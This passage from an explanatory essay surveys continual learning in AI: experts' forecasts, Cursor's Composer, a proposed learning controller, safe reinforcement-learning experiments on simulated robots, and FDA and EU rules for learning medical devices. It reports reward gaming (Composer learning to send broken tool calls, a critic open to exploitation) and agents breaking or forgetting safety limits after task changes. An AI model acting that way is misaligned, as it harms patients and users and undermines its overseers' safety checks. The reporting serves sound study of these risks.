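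Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), also considers learning central. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and "rely on continual learning" instead. He imagined a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn. One chapter of the interview is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment". The Dwarkesh Podcast introduces the interview with his remark that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

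People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others doubt that a separate solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger versions of existing systems to achieve something indistinguishable from human learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. Transformer also quotes him as writing that models could transform the world even without continual learning.

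People disagree partly because they use "continual learning" to refer to several abilities. These include storing a fact about a user, updating a shared model every few hours and learning a job over six months, but only the last would satisfy Patel. Someone thinking of the first two can reasonably say that the problem is nearly solved.

Patel and Greenblatt disagree about whether present methods can achieve continual learning. Patel sees no obvious way to fit it into current models, and he thinks having a model build its own practice problems from a user's comments would be very hard. Greenblatt replies that people probably learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He thinks models need more examples than people to learn the same thing and judge their own work less reliably. He considers both weaknesses measurable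 and expects them to improve gradually.

Greenblatt's second point matters most for a system that learns without supervision. Composer learned to send broken tool calls because Cursor's reward scored its work wrongly. If it had needed fewer examples, it would only have learned to do this sooner. Learning faster could make such a system worse unless its work is also judged more accurately.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) applies this argument to the money AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website that enough varied practice might teach a model how to learn. SEAL offers a little support for this reply,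 since practising on 50 passages at a time made the model better at learning from passages it had never seen. But the new passages were of the same kind, whereas an unfamiliar job would differ much more from what a model had practised.

Patel also expects diminishing returns from pooling what many copies of a model learn. He suggests that the first thousand copies working as consultants might learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less. Another reader objected that many jobs include a long series of rare problems, so even the billionth copy might meet something new. Puffer's results partly support both views, since adding more random video sessions hardly helped, but keeping rare ones seemed to help.

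Readers on the same site quote Patel's forecast that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Cursor's live training of Composer, which it reported in March 2026, fits the first part of this forecast. In reply to Patel's June essay, someone who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had described a similar stage in which developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day. The scenario placed that stage in early 2027, so this one product reached it about a year early.

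Composer is weaker support for Douglas's prediction. Cursor combined feedback from all its users into one set of weights, so the model could learn what programmers generally accept but not what one team had taught it over six months. It is unclear whether that is "satisfying", because Douglas's phrase does not set a standard. Patel's example of a video editor who learns to understand one channel's audience would be a better test, because an employer could compare the assistant's work with that of a person hired on the same day.

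### A controller that decides when to learn

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think the whole arrangement needs to change. They write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that people do the learning for them by collecting data, choosing training methods and rebuilding the model when conditions change. This describes the usual practice well, though it overlooks cases such as Composer. It is also close to Behdin and colleagues' objection to retraining from outside.

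The proposal has three parts. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting the next word or the next frame of a video. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M, the controller, decides which of them should learn, from what data, and when.

System M would monitor a few internal signals, such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and respond by connecting or disconnecting the other parts, without processing the data itself. If prediction errors rose, for instance, it might switch a robot from carrying out a task to exploring, store the new experience in memory, and later replay it to System A for training. Dupoux and colleagues compare this to sleep, when the brain mostly shuts out the senses and stops movement while it replays memories and learns from them.

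This addresses a limitation of SEAL, which does not control when it learns. But errors can also rise because the task has become harder for every model, so System M would need to estimate how much an update would improve performance, as Regol and colleagues' method does for retraining. Dupoux and colleagues list learning progress as a possible signal, which could help, but they leave the choice of signals and the rules for using them to later work. They call the design a blueprint and give no experimental results for the whole system.

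System M would also be a fixed policy. Dupoux and colleagues propose that its main rules stay the same throughout the agent's life, much as animals inherit instincts that guide their learning. The agent could then adapt its knowledge and actions, but not how it decides when to adapt. If conditions changed so much that those rules no longer worked, people would have to replace them.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding good rules by imitating evolution. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, this would mean simulating millions of whole agent lifetimes and favouring the versions of System M whose agents learned quickly in varied surroundings. The simulators would need to run faster than real time and reproduce physics and social life realistically. Behdin and colleagues criticise varied simulator training for covering only the conditions people think of,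 and this criticism would apply here too.

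## Robots and medical devices: changing a policy where errors do harm

A news site whose headline picker learns to choose badly loses clicks until somebody notices, but patients may be injured if software learns to recommend the wrong ventilator settings. Computing costs and lost plasticity matter for robots and medical devices too, but the main difficulty is knowing whether a changed policy is still safe.

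### The case for a fixed policy

When a policy is fixed, the version in use is the one that engineers tested. Suppose a manufacturer tests a device on 3,000 cases and finds no harmful errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the manufacturer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. After an update, the result applies only to the old policy. The weights may have changed only slightly, but in a large network it is hard to tell from the size of that change how much the behaviour has changed. A device that updated itself every night would need another 3,000 test cases a day to support the same claim.

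Faults are also easier to trace when every hospital runs the same fixed policy. If forty hospitals use version 7 and one reports a missed alarm, engineers can give version 7 the same readings, reproduce the error and warn the other thirty-nine. If the software learns separately at each hospital, there are forty policies, and the one that failed may have changed again before anyone investigates.

Finally, a fixed policy does not need to experiment. MSN's service chose a third of its stories at random to learn what readers liked, but trying random ventilator pressures on patients would be dangerous. An agent that learns only from reward has to take a harmful action to learn that it is harmful, and later improvements do not help the patient it harmed.

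The risk of harm is a strong reason not to let a policy change without supervision. It is a weaker reason to avoid periodic retraining, because a manufacturer can test each new version before release and record which hospitals use it.

### How a fixed policy becomes unsafe

The result of a safety test depends on the test conditions as well as the policy. Suppose a device harms 2% of patients with a certain lung disease and nobody else. If 1% of the patients in the trial have the disease, the overall error rate is 0.02%, and a trial of 3,000 cases is more likely than not to show no errors. If an ageing population later raises the share of patients with the disease to 30%, the error rate of the unchanged policy rises to 0.6%, six times the 0.1% rate that the trial seemed to rule out.

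Equipment changes too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or appearance of the images a model receives. A frozen model may then misread them even though the patients and their illnesses are the same.

Such examples show how clinical models can decay but not how often they do. Most of the models in the survey by Vela and colleagues got worse with age. The survey included hospital waiting times, but a bad forecast of waiting times usually does less harm than a missed diagnosis.

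Retraining a clinical model can also make it worse, because its predictions affect the data it later learns from. Suppose an alarm flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would deteriorate without early treatment. Doctors treat them all, and only 100 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records may learn that such patients have a 10% risk instead of 40% and stop raising the alarm. If doctors then stop treating such patients early, 400 in every 1,000 will deteriorate. A fixed model would not develop this error. To prevent it in a retrained model, engineers have to account for the treatment each patient received.

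The reply therefore shows that somebody has to monitor a fixed policy and replace or withdraw it when it no longer suits the conditions, not that the policy should update itself.

### Learning to walk again without breaking the speed limit

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep learning and still stay within safety limits, using three simulated robots. The first, a flat "cheetah" with a front and a back leg, earned reward for running forwards but was not supposed to exceed 3.2 metres a second. Every million steps it lost a leg or got one back. The second, a four-legged "ant", had a limit of 2.6 metres a second and lost two legs at a time. The third, an arm, had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its target,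 and the safety penalty at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

They compared eight learning methods, all based on PPO or a close relative. Ordinary PPO ignored the limits. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID came from research on safe learning and took the cost into account when updating the policy. Two others came from research on continual learning and tried to prevent forgetting. One of them replayed old experience, and the other used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier conditions:

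penalty = sum over all weights of (λ/2) × importance × (new weight − old weight)².

A weight's importance depends on how strongly small changes in it affect the probabilities of the actions the old policy took. The constant λ sets the trade-off between adapting to the new conditions and preserving what the agent learned in the old ones.

The last two methods were the researchers' own. Safe EWC uses EWC and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but protects weights less if they mattered during costly behaviour, so that the agent can unlearn that behaviour.

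The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over five runs. Reward and success are measured at the end of each phase, and cost is the total of violations during learning.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: cost | Ant: reward | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
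| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

No method both adapted well and stayed within the limits on all three robots. Safe EWC came closest on the two walking robots. On the cheetah, its safety violations were 95% lower than PPO's and its reward was 22% lower, but part of PPO's extra reward came from breaking the speed limit. When an earlier condition returned, Safe EWC had lost 18% of what it had gained there, while CPO had lost about 59%. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the paper that introduced Safe EWC, had already found that ordinary EWC forgets less than CPO but heavily violates the safety limits.

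Safe EWC mostly failed on the arm. Each step with the mug lying flat had a cost of 90, which took 450 points off the reward. The agent seems to have learned to keep the arm nearly still, which avoids spills. The averages for the arm are also very uncertain. For example, PPO's average cost was 112,210, with a standard deviation of 245,724 across runs and tasks.

Safe EWC reduces an agent's reward when it breaks a safety limit, but does not prevent it from doing so. Ignoring a small deduction for effort, the cheetah's reward at each step is its speed, minus 5 if it exceeds the speed limit. Its reward is 3.2 just below the limit and only 1 at 6 metres a second, but above 8.2 metres a second it would get more reward than by staying within the limit. Engineers can raise the penalty, but the results for the arm suggest that a large penalty can stop an agent from doing its job.

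CF-EWC lets an agent forget the weights behind unsafe behaviour, but this does not teach the agent what is safe, and the method reduced violations only a little, if at all. Its violation cost was 6,294 on the cheetah and 11,209 on the ant, close to that of ordinary EWC.

The most worrying result for deployed systems is that CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose sharply again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot the limit when its reward changed. An agent may therefore be least safe just after a change, when its operators also know least about the new conditions.

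Real deployments are harder in some ways. The researchers told the agents when each task changed, and they applied the limits only on average, so an agent could sometimes exceed them. They left open how to handle limits that an agent must never break, such as those on a rocket engine.

In other ways, the experiment is too pessimistic. The agents learned from random weights, so the recorded safety violations include those of robots that could not yet walk. A company would do that part of the training in a simulator. The comparison also has no frozen policy. A cheetah with a policy frozen after it learned to walk on two legs might have fallen over when it lost one. If it never broke the speed limit, this measure would have rated it perfectly safe even though it was useless.

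### Adapting a robot dog without a reward

A robot outside the laboratory often has no reward signal. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) presents TEMPO, a method that updates a walking policy without one. It uses a second network, the critic, which learns during training to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. Engineers usually discard the critic after training, but TEMPO freezes it and changes the policy so that the critic rates its actions more highly.

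The robot stores up to 16,000 recent observations, which take up about 3 megabytes. Every 128 steps, TEMPO draws 2,000 of them and makes one small change to the policy's weights to increase

the average of [the critic's estimate + 0.5 × the uncertainty of that estimate].

The uncertainty here is the entropy of the critic's forecast, which is higher when the forecast covers a wider range of outcomes. Alfarra and colleagues include it because the critic was not trained on the new conditions, and a policy trained only to maximise the critic's estimates could exploit its errors, much as in reward hacking. TEMPO also gives more weight to difficult moments. It scores each observation at about 1 divided by the critic's estimate, so a stumble with an estimate of 2 scores five times as high as a steady step with an estimate of 10. TEMPO keeps high-scoring observations in memory longer and draws them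 more often.

The researchers trained a policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat simulated ground. They then added weight to the robot's body or one of its lower legs, or made the ground rough. The table shows the average return for the frozen policy, for a simpler method called QMAX that follows the critic's estimates alone, and for TEMPO.

| Condition | Frozen | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
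| 4 kg on a lower leg | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| 5 kg on a lower leg | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| 5 kg on the body | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| 7.5 kg on the body | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Rocky ground, 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| Rocky ground, 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

TEMPO helped in every condition and widened the range of conditions the robot could handle, but performance still fell beyond that range. With 7.5 kg on its body, the adapting robot did about as well as a robot with a frozen policy did with 5 kg. On the roughest ground, the adapting robot did worse than the frozen one did on the next roughest.

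In another test, conditions grew steadily worse while the robot walked. After each change, TEMPO recovered faster than QMAX and levelled off at a higher return. When the robot went back to flat ground, both methods matched the original policy without further adaptation, so Alfarra and colleagues found no sign of forgetting. The cheetah test was much harder because its agents had to learn a new way of running each time, while TEMPO makes small corrections to a policy that already works.

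The researchers also fixed weight plates to two legs of a real Go2 and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, with improvement on all five commands. This is a useful gain, although a single four-minute adaptation resembles recalibration more than continual learning.

The frozen policies were probably weaker than those on most working robots, because the researchers deliberately trained them without varying the conditions. They also tested Rapid Motor Adaptation, which estimates the current conditions while the robot walks and gives the policy that estimate as an input. It did better than a version with the estimate frozen, and adding TEMPO improved it further, so good inputs provided only part of the benefit of adaptation.

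TEMPO has no safety limits, and the main results measure reward and speed, not falls or collisions. It also favors uncertain outcomes, which could be a problem near people, where an engineer might want the robot to avoid any action that could end very badly. Because the critic never changes, TEMPO can adapt to a heavier load but not to a new goal.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

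In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices that could seriously harm patients. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. For a model that needs retraining every few months, this would make each update very expensive.

Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to get planned changes approved along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA explained what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

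- a description of each planned change, including how often updates will occur and whether they will be automatic
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers data, retraining, the results a new version must achieve, and its release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, a new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it without a new application, updates the label, informs users and records the change.

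Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. Because the plan compares each version with the original device, as Cursor could do with Composer, ten updates cannot lower the sensitivity by more than 2 points in total, apart from measurement error. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that if patients become harder to assess, even the best available update may fail the test, and the old version may stay in use even though it performs worse than the update.

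Testing also limits how often the manufacturer can update the device. If the new version's true sensitivity is still 90%, the manufacturer needs roughly 1,800 cases of instability to have a good chance of showing that it exceeds 88%. A group of hospitals with 100 such cases a week would take 18 weeks to collect them. If every update needs new test cases, the best interval between updates may depend more on the time needed to collect them than on the cost of computing.

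In the FDA's example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer may not advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan did not include it or any way of testing it. In another example, a manufacturer needs a new application because it retrained ventilator software as planned but had to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal.

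The plan thus differs from open-ended learning mainly in what the manufacturer must decide beforehand. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The agency does not rule out continual learning, and its guidance covers devices that update automatically, even continuously, and devices that adapt separately to each hospital. For automatic updates, the agency suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what can change, and asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

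Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans under all three of its main routes for approving devices. These plans work best for foreseeable changes, such as new data from the same kind of patient or an additional model of X-ray machine. They offer little help with what Behdin and colleagues call emergent novelty. In the first weeks of a pandemic, for example, a manufacturer might need a change that nobody had thought to include in its plan.

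### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to both fixed and learning systems. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many medical devices.

Article 15, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The alarm that learned from patients it had helped to save would be an example of such a loop. The rule does not mention periodically retrained systems, although retraining on the same records would create the same loop.

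Under the Act, providers (the companies that put systems on the market) must also monitor their systems after release. According to Recital 155, this should help them deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring would also reveal the decay of a frozen model.

As in the United States, the Act lets a device keep changing if the provider has set out the changes beforehand. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

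These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus amendments, which postponed them. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for products already covered by other safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. The amendments also limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already offers equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details.

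The Act may not apply directly to many robots. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the provisional agreement of May 2026 exempted machinery and let the Commission add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation. The rules for a factory robot that adapts as it works will therefore depend largely on what the Commission adds.

### Testing a policy that will change

Both sets of rules assume that someone can usefully assess a learning system before release. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, questions this in a column in Mint. Language models are tested for safety before release because their weights do not change afterwards. If models learned during use, he argues, a test would show only what a model could do on the day of the test. A small model might also become far more capable than expected for its size while staying below the thresholds for regulatory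 attention. His example is a model that learns from a hospital's work and becomes very good at identifying treatments that could kill a patient undetected.

SEAL's success with hand-picked visual puzzles, which Matthan relies on, does not show that a small model can become broadly dangerous by learning during deployment. His other worry, that a model may forget its safety training as its weights change, has better support. CPO violated its safety limit more often when its task changed, even though the limit stayed the same. CPO is a method for controlling simulated robots, so language models may behave differently, but the result shows that an agent can lose a safety constraint while learning something unrelated.

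A test before release is also less informative the more the policy can change afterwards. TEMPO made small changes to an existing policy, which still worked normally on flat ground. Engineers can restrict learning further by updating only a small part of a network or by rejecting any version that fails a fixed set of safety tests. The FDA similarly assesses the procedure for changing a device as well as the device itself. A manufacturer could also run hundreds of copies through different simulated deployments before release and count how many break a limit. This would test the learning procedure directly, but only in conditions someone had thought to simulate.

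Matthan concludes that developers should build safeguards that survive continued learning, and that their liability should then end, just as an electricity company's liability ends at the meter. Whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken. This would give hospitals a strong reason to be careful about what their models learn from. But the comparison fits badly when the learning method itself is at fault. A hospital can choose which records to supply, but it usually cannot tell whether an algorithm will forget a safety limit when conditions change, and it cannot repair one that does. The manufacturer is much better placed to do both.
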